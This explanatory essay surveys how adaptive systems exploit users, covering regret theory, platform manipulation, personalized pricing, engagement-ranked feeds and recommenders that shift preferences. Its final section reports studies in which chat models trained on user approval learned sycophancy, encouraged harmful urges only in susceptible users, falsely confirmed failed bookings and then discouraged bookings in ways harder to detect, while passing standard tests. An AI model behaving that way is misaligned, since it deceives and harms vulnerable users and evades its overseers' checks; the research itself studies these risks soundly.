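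If the ordinary method's external regret over J decisions is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term appears because the method makes only T/τ decisions and keeps each one for τ rounds. The second covers the start of each block, when the system's memory still includes older choices, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Lengthening the blocks increases the first term but reduces the second. When R(J) grows like √J, as it does for EXP3, the best block length grows like T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3).

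Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between two options with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the system remembers one past choice. Over a million rounds, EXP3 with blocks of 47 rounds has policy regret of at most about 43,000, or 4% of the maximum possible payoff. Without blocks, its external regret is at most about 3,100. Over 1,000 rounds with blocks of five, the policy regret bound is 425, which gives little protection to a person who shops once a week.

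Users can do better when the system's only reaction is to charge a fee for switching options. If they see every option's payoff, they can keep policy regret to about √T. But Feng and Loh prove that seeing every payoff doesn't help against some systems that remember one choice. Their system bases today's payoff on yesterday's choice and charges a fee for switching. Similarly, if a loyalty scheme bases its rewards on last week's purchase, a shopper who sees all of today's offers still doesn't learn what a different purchase last week would have earned.

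In general, therefore, no method can guarantee regret over T rounds that grows more slowly than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. But Feng and Loh's lower bound is T^(2/3) / (500 log₂ T), a total of only about 1 when T is a million. The bound establishes how fast regret must grow, but not how much a real user would lose.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

In the cart example, a user cannot keep both kinds of regret low. In any given week, buying at once is $1 better than leaving the item in the cart, so a user with no external regret has to buy at once nearly every week. That user earns about $2 a week, when $6 was available.

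*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a general theorem of this kind for systems that remember two or more past choices. In its example, if a user's last two choices were the same, making that choice again earns 1/2 and changing earns 1, like a welcome offer for new customers. If the last two choices differed, the user earns 0 whatever they do.

The example needs a small correction, because a user who repeats the pattern "first, first, second, second" also averages 1/2 and has no regret of either kind. Raising the reward for staying to 0.6 fixes this. The user then does best by staying forever, which averages 0.6. But the other option would have given a reward of 1 in every round, so the external regret is 0.4 per round. A user with no external regret can average at most about 0.53.

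The conflict disappears if the system also learns slowly. The four researchers prove that when both sides use "stable" no-regret methods, such as exponential weights or EXP3, each side also has low policy regret. A method is stable if changing the last few moves in its history barely changes the probabilities it assigns to its next move.

This result is weaker than it first appears, because policy regret here replaces only the user's last m choices, where m must be much smaller than √T. Over a million rounds, the comparison covers a change of behaviour lasting well under 1,000 rounds, and a slow learner hardly reacts in that time. The theorem doesn't cover what would have happened if the user had behaved differently from the start. It also doesn't cover a system that changes its prices abruptly, as the sellers in earlier examples did.

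### Reactions to a whole way of behaving

Many services respond to how a customer generally behaves, and a customer's choice today can change which options exist tomorrow. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies repeated episodes of several steps, in which both sides' actions change the situation. A user's "policy" is a plan for what to do in each situation, and it may assign probabilities to different actions. The system can respond to the user's current policy as well as past ones, so its response can depend on the probabilities of the user's next choice.

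As before, the user can't keep policy regret low if the system has unlimited memory. In this setting, limiting its memory isn't enough. A system that changes how it reacts from episode to episode can force the user to play exponentially many episodes before learning anything useful. Even if the system always reacts the same way, the user may have to try nearly every policy. With ten situations, five steps and two actions, there are about 10¹⁵ policies that don't randomize.

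The researchers therefore also assume that the system responds similarly to similar policies. If the system also has limited memory and a fixed way of reacting, there is a method whose policy regret grows like √T. This is slower than the T^(2/3) needed in general, because a fixed reaction lets the user keep using what they learned earlier. Even so, with ten situations, five steps and two actions on each side, the bound on regret per episode falls to a tenth of the possible payoff only after about a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

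*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to users who have only partial information about their situation. A shopper, for example, doesn't see the profile a shop has built of them. The method works out which models of the world and the system still fit the data, then picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It keeps to that policy for a stretch of episodes, but stops early if the model behind it no longer fits the data.

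Policy regret again grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Arora proves that no method can improve on this rate, even against a system that ignores the user's past behaviour. The guarantee also covers systems whose memory fades at a steady rate instead of stopping after a fixed number of episodes. But the system's response must still change smoothly with the user's policy, which excludes a shop that raises its prices as soon as a customer crosses some threshold.

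### Platforms that learn from similar users

A platform can know how to steer a user without having watched that user. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that learns from similar people's reactions to its products which ones will look better to the user than they are. A chat assistant can similarly learn to treat susceptible users differently.

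Each product is either good or bad. A bad product may be "glossy", meaning that something hides its faults for a while, such as an attractive design or a cost that comes later. A user who keeps buying a bad product that isn't glossy eventually gets clear bad news about it, but a glossy one produces no bad news while the gloss lasts. A good product never produces bad news, so the longer a user goes without any, the better they think the product is.

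The platform offers one product at a time and charges exactly what the user expects it to be worth. In an invented example, a good product is worth $100 a month, a bad one is worth nothing, and the user initially thinks the two are equally likely. Half of the bad products are glossy. Gloss lasts ten months on average, and bad news about a bad product without gloss arrives after one month on average. The paper's formulas then give the following results.

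| Month | Price if there has been no bad news | Chance of no bad news, glossy product | Chance of no bad news, other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | $60 | 96% | 79% |
| 3 | $70 | 82% | 68% |
| 6 | $77 | 61% | 67% |
| 12 | $86 | 33% | 67% |

The glossy product is worthless, and the platform has this information. But for about five months, that product is more likely than the others to keep selling at a rising price. A platform that gives enough weight to those months will offer it first, and the user will pay up to about $77 a month for no benefit.

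If the gloss lasts only about a week on average, a glossy product has a 7% chance of getting through three months without bad news. The platform then earns more by steering the user away from that product. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that users gain from what the platform knows when gloss fades fast enough and lose when it lasts long enough, while the platform gains in both cases.

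Users break even on average when the platform lacks this knowledge, because it charges what they expect the product to be worth to them and their expectations are accurate. A platform with the knowledge still charges what users expect, but its choice of product makes those expectations too low or too high.

When gloss lasts, a larger selection leaves the user worse off if there are already enough products and the user initially gives each one close to even odds of being good. The platform is then more likely to find a glossy product that the user thinks is about as good as the rest. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), keeps all three results.

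No-regret learning doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the user to see what each purchase was really worth. In the model, the user sees only whether bad news has arrived. Hiding one's own purchases doesn't help much either, since the platform learns about gloss from other people.

The harmful result also depends on users not realizing what the platform knows. They understand that products can be glossy, but infer nothing from which product the platform offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a fully rational user could treat any departure from the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then not use its knowledge. This would protect the user from glossy products, but also stop the platform from steering them towards better ones. The researchers leave open whether people will learn to be this suspicious.

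### Prices that follow the customer's behaviour

The best evidence on real prices comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to explain how their products work. The FTC (2025) published early findings from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

The tools can draw on mouse movements, purchase history and items left in a cart. Some can recommend new prices every minute. Others change which products a shopper sees first, or which customers get a discount. The FTC also found that the six companies had worked with at least 250 businesses, from grocers to clothing shops.

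One of the FTC's examples closely resembles the shopper with the cart. A pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who buy less often. A regular customer who compares products at the prices on offer may have no external regret, but could have paid less by buying irregularly.

In another example, a betting site tries to keep visitors from leaving by showing a pop-up with popular sporting events when they hesitate on the homepage or move the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. This comes close to observing the choice itself, since the site reacts to a visitor's decision to leave before the visitor acts on it.

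Both examples are hypothetical. The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so it published no case of a named company charging a particular customer more because of what they had done. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) quotes the agency's later complaint that the study "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, dissented over the release of the 2025 findings, but the criticism seems fair. The findings are good evidence of what the tools can do, but only weakly indicate how often shops use them to raise prices.

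In October 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data. Several deny setting individual prices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026). Delta said it has never used personal data to target customers with individual fares and doesn't plan to. Walmart's chief executive said the company doesn't base prices on a customer's income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Instacart said that retailers set the prices on its site. Most of the answers are due in mid-December 2026, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026).

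The orders also cover pay, where the user is a driver or courier choosing among jobs. The FTC wants to know whether companies base offers on a worker's record of accepting earlier ones, and whether they hide some jobs from some workers. If a company did lower its offers to people who accept low-paying jobs, a driver could be right to take each job when considered separately and still lose by taking them all. Policy regret includes this loss, but external regret does not. Instacart said that it bases pay only on features of the job, such as distance and the number of items.

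If shops use the tools as the FTC describes, the conditions for low policy regret are hard to meet. A shop can keep a purchase history for years, so its memory may be longer than any block of choices a customer could reasonably stick to. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that the grocer Kroger had collected data on individual shoppers' income, family size and education, as CBS News noted in *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*. Many of the tools also sort customers into groups, such as new parents, so one purchase can move a shopper into another group and abruptly change their offers. The √T guarantees don't cover such jumps, and the block method covers them only if old purchases eventually stop affecting the shop's offers.

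## Feeds ranked by engagement, and recommenders that change what users want

Social media feeds also react to what each user has done before, but most are free. They make money from advertisements, so their operators earn more when people stay longer and look at more posts.

A feed chooses posts by predicting how the user will react to each candidate. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

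A feed can combine these predictions by giving each reaction a weight. Suppose a like counts 1, a long look 5 and a reply 10, whether the user replying is delighted or furious. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a long look and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.45. An insulting political post has chances of 4%, 10% and 6%, so it scores 1.14 and appears first.

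### When longer visits leave users worse off

An operator who only wants to make people happy can still harm them by ranking content by engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such an operator to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guests were hoping the host would take it away.

In their model, each user has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the user's own, and an impulsive self that acts faster. While the user is still interested, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see one more, whatever the reflective self would prefer. On average,

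items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's gain per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If the gain would be negative, the reflective self stays away. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Items per visit | User's gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, no impulse to continue | 10 | 5 |
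| q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.85 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |
| q = 0.933, no impulse to continue | 15 | 7.5 |

An operator who sees only the length of visits can't tell the two 15-item feeds apart, although one gives the user a utility of 7.5 and the other gives none. Making the content more tempting also looks like steady progress to this operator until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the feed with the longest visits always gives the user zero utility.

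Temptation can sometimes help the user, because tempting items may also be better. Suppose an item's value is 1.5 + 0.4p instead of 1.5. The user's gain then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and visits last nearly 19 items.

No-regret learning does little to protect this user. Someone who decides every day whether to open the app has no external regret at the 15-item maximum, because staying away would also have gained them nothing. If the operator can vary only temptation, 15 items is also its commitment value. The operator takes the full value of the visit in the user's time, just as a seller can charge a buyer an item's full value.

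The model assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed could keep returning even though visits leave them worse off.

### What users say about the posts chosen for them

High engagement may still reflect what people want. For instance, users often reach extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, so recommendations may not be the reason they watch.

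Milli and colleagues tried to separate users' deliberate choices from the effect of the ranking. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves something from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and 0.5 moves it to about the 69th. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the ranked posts, but also happier.

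Users liked the ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, but for political posts the ranking seems to have diverged from what users said they wanted. This audit gives little reason to think the ranking served users badly for other posts.

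Asking users what they want has a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues picked each user's ten favourites from the roughly 20 posts, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. The selected posts were less hostile towards the user's own side but about as hostile towards the other side. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

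### Experiments that changed the feed

The audit couldn't show whether a ranked feed changes people over time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a browser extension that reordered X feeds without the company's help. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence.

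The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. One group then saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so users can easily miss steering of this size.

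Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found nothing similar. During the 2020 US election, academics working with their owner, Meta, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Other trials cut reshared posts, political advertisements or posts from like-minded sources. None of the trials detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

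Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. Effects below are in standard deviations.

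| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Except for the last row, every effect of switching the ranking on is statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a small sample can't explain its lack of significant effects.

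The ranking showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts. If Facebook and Instagram work the same way, the 2020 studies removed the ranking after it had influenced whom people followed.

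This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) quotes a member of the research team, who calls the effects small by the usual conventions but notes that they appeared in seven weeks, while many people have used ranked feeds for years. It is unknown whether the effects would keep growing.

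*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, who each had either an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that were compassionate or likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources.

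Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The study had ten main outcomes, so a result at this level of significance could have been chance, but the effect is similar in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. X could apparently have made its feed slightly less divisive without reducing the time users spent on it.

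The benefit to users themselves is less clear. Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds (by 0.038 standard deviations) and no change in well-being. The added news reduced polarization most but also had the largest negative effect on users' experience.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and his team built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, a feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the vote, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement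 feed did.

The engagement feed also made users see their network as more hostile to the other party. It didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared, so an operator that looked only at behaviour would have missed this effect.

### How a recommender can gain by changing preferences

If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes instead of only catering to the ones users already have. A recommender that maximizes only the next click may do this by accident. One trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize total reward over many steps, has a direct incentive to do it. Chat assistants trained on users' approval may have the same incentive.

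Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh called this "user tampering" in 2021. In their simulation of a political news feed, the recommender learned to start by polarizing users, because polarized users clicked more reliably later.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates how recommenders change users' preferences and tests a remedy. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the user values items more the closer they lie to that direction. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be shown. Users whose preferences point in some directions also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage.

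The long-run recommender moved nearly everyone to one of these predictable regions. The short-sighted one pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

To discourage such shifts, the researchers changed what the recommender maximizes. Write xₜ for the item the user picks at step t, and uₜ for the user's preferences at that point. Let u₀ be the preferences they started with, and let wₜ be the preferences they would have had by then with randomly chosen recommendations. The value of an item under given preferences is the product of the two. The recommender maximizes the expected sum of

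xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·wₜ

An item therefore gets full credit only if it suits the user as they are now, as they used to be, and as they would have become with a random feed. The table scores each recommender's choices by all three standards.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
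| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-run recommender scores highest when judged by users' current preferences and lowest by the other two standards. The penalty reverses this but lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but few companies that depend on engagement would accept it voluntarily.

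An operator can't observe users' preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from past choices. The researchers trained a model of the users on 7,500 simulated histories and then trained recommenders against that model. The user model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the dangerous one, the unpenalized long-run recommender, giving it a total of 7.17 over the three standards when the true figure was 3.36. An operator could use such a model to choose between designs, but should be wary of using it to certify that one is safe.

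The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to shift preferences, and the penalized version, as expected, did well on the total it was trained to maximize. The simulation shows that such an incentive can lead a recommender to shift preferences and that a penalty can counter this, but it doesn't measure how much real feeds change people.

### When almost any recommendation succeeds

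A simpler model makes the incentive easier to see. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, the user's preferences p and each item q are arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After each item, the preferences move to

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

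Suppose a viewer is nearly indifferent to true-crime videos and would rate one at 0.17. With η = 0.1, a feed that shows nothing else raises the rating to 0.76 after 20 videos and above 0.99 after 50. The feed's total shortfall from a perfect rating of 1 on every video levels off at about 13, so its average shortfall per video goes to zero even though it learned almost nothing about the viewer. Repeating any other item would also bring the average shortfall to zero, as long as the viewer likes that item at least slightly at first.

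Dean and Morgenstern conclude that high ratings are too easy a goal, and instead ask how a recommender can keep preferences roughly unchanged. For example, a listener might like jazz and classical music equally and rate each at 0.71. If the recommender plays only jazz, the ratings eventually get close to 1, but the listener stops caring for classical music. Alternating between the two pulls the listener equally in both directions, so their taste doesn't change and the ratings stay at about 0.7.

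The researchers' method finds such a mixture in general if the stock of items is varied enough. It first has to learn the user's preferences from their reactions, but every test recommendation also changes those preferences. Shortfall is now measured by how far the user's preferences have moved from where they started. If the recommender knows the initial preferences, its total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations.

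### Regret when the user has changed

Regret guarantees hold no matter how the system sets the payoffs, but they don't protect users from a system that sets them by changing what users want.

Suppose a viewer chooses between a documentary and short clips on each of 100 evenings. At first, the documentary is worth 8 to them and the clips are worth 4. The feed puts clips at the top, and the viewer watches them every evening. After 30 evenings, the clips are worth 10 to them and the documentary is worth only 3.

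| Preferences used to judge | Clips every evening | Documentaries every evening | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the viewer had on each evening | 820 | 450 | 0 |
| Those they had at the start | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Those they had at the end | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |

A viewer who reports their own satisfaction has no regret, either evening by evening or looking back. Even policy regret doesn't detect the change, because if the viewer had watched documentaries from the start, their tastes would have stayed the same and they would have gained 800, less than 820.

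The cap on the system's earnings also weakens. This cap, the commitment value, depends on which options the user finds best, so a feed that makes its most profitable content more attractive raises the cap. A user with low swap regret still limits the feed's earnings, but only to this higher cap.

Real feeds usually provide enough rounds for a user to reach low regret. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues viewed an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, a user could bring their external regret below about 1.3% of the maximum payoff within a year, if they treated each post as a choice between reading and skipping and learned its value only by reading it. But this assumes that the user can judge what a post was worth to them, and that the feed hasn't changed the standard they judge by.

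Low policy regret also requires that old choices stop affecting what the system offers. Users of X who followed accounts under the ranked feed kept seeing posts from those accounts after turning the ranking off. Users can unfollow the accounts, but they have less reason to once they agree with the posts.

### Whose preferences should count

Measuring this harm also requires a baseline, in this case a set of preferences to judge by. The easiest to define is what the user preferred before using the system, but people's preferences also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and warn that a recommender optimized for it alone would act to keep users' preferences from changing at all.

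The paper uses random recommendations as a stand-in for how someone's preferences would develop with access to all content and the ability to take it in, since nobody can observe that. But a random feed influences people too. In the paper's simulation, it moved users away from their starting point in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A chronological feed may also reflect earlier recommendations, because they may have affected which accounts the user follows. Once someone has used a ranked feed for years, it may be impossible to find out what they would have wanted without it.

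Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both benchmarks penalize changes the user welcomes. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a recommender that slowly taught him to enjoy them would benefit him. By contrast, someone with a guilty pleasure likes something and wishes they didn't.

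Ashton and Franklin therefore want recommenders to learn people's preferences about their own preferences, including how they are willing to let them change. A recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they can correct them.

They concede that a recommender might also change these deeper preferences, and then change ordinary tastes with the user's apparent consent. This objection is serious, but deeper preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. An operator could also record them before a user's first visit and ask again later, which would at least reveal any change. These preferences are therefore the most promising of the three benchmarks. However, recommenders would have to predict how each item affects a person,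 and nobody has yet shown that they can do this reliably outside simulations.

### How far ahead a user has to look

Users can also try to train a feed by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile. The paper's model reverses the usual order of commitment. Users first settle on a way of responding, and the recommender then adapts to it to maximize engagement.

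In one of the paper's examples, a woman opens a music service while working. She wants calm music, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. Her reflective self decides whether to start listening to a suggestion, and her impulsive self decides how long she continues. The service suggests the singer by default because other customers do want the singer.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per suggestion and the singer is worth 8. Accepting every suggestion gains 8 each time. If she refuses the singer once, she gains nothing from that suggestion, but the service learns what kind of listener she is and offers calm music from then on, for a gain of 10 each time. Write r for the value of the singer, R for the value of calm music, and γ for how much she values each suggestion relative to the one before it. Refusing is better if γ is greater than r/R.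 Her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must therefore be longer than

R / (R − r)

which is five suggestions here. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would need to look more than 20 suggestions ahead. Someone less patient accepts the singer every time, and her loss compared with a patient user keeps growing.

The threshold applies only when too few people share her aim to influence what the service suggests first. If enough people share it, their known habit of refusing the singer is sufficient to make the service start with calm music, and none of them has to give anything up.

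A button for signalling disinterest can shorten the horizon, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Pressing it identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can then accept the singer almost half the time and still make calm music the better choice for the service. Her required horizon falls from 5 suggestions to 3.25, or from 20 to 11.5 if the singer is worth 9.5.

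Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the service has correctly learned how they respond, and that their interests stay fixed throughout a session. The last assumption is doubtful for a feed that changes tastes. The more she enjoys the singer, the longer the horizon she needs, and once she values the singer as much as calm music, no horizon is long enough.

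## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Chat assistants can learn from their users' reactions much as feeds do. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer can train the next version of the model to earn more approval. These ratings are free, unlike those from paid raters, and often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate a reply before they know how its advice will work out. A model can therefore raise its ratings either by giving better replies or by changing how people judge them.

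The best-known way of doing this is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. It means agreeing with a user's beliefs, or saying what the user wants to hear, when the facts or good judgment don't support it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers have usually started with paid raters, who compare two replies to the same message. The developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chat model so that it gives high-scoring replies more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to flattery. Write π(y) for the probability that the original model gives reply y, and r(y) for that reply's score. Ideal training makes the new probability proportional to

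π(y) × e^(β r(y))

where β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing replies score 1 point higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, training with β = 1 lowers the rate from 20% to 8%.

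The effect of training therefore depends on which kind of reply scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

Most people do not necessarily like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings and found that raters chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right. The margin also depended on who was rating and how. When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points,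 while raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Thumbs-up ratings differ from paid ratings mainly in that they come from the user who wrote the message. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user's message, however, reveals a lot about the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more flattery when the person asking is also the rater, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that agree with it.

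Suppose some users want validation and give a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering replies and 20% of candid ones, while everyone else gives a thumbs-up to 30% of flattering replies and 50% of candid ones. The table shows how many thumbs-up the model gets per 100 replies.

| Share of users who want validation | Candid with everyone | Flatters everyone | Flatters only those who want it |
|---|---|---|---|
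| 2% | 49.4 | 31.2 | 50.8 |
| 25% | 42.5 | 45 | 60 |

If a model can distinguish users who want validation from those who don't, it gets more approval by flattering the first group, however small. Otherwise, flattering everyone increases approval once more than about 22% of users want validation. Experiments have produced both patterns.

### Targeting a susceptible few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and a second language model rated its replies on their behalf. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

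| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see this | Say that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
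| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The safety-trained model rarely did most of these things at first, but a few rounds of training on user feedback changed that. In the initial experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and still gave the other 98% suitable advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which hinted that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible.

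Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests.

The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user would eventually discover.

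Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the changes. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as before training. A test that averages over ordinary users will miss behaviour that the model shows only to a few.

These experiments are two years old. They used Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 models, which are small by current standards, and no real people gave ratings. They show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial assistants.

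### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to improve the mood of simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but this wish was hidden from the model. The researchers varied the share of such users, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

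Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but each ten-point increase in their share raised it by three to four points. After training with them, the model distinguished who was at fault about as well as before, but it sided more readily with all posters, including those whom readers had cleared.

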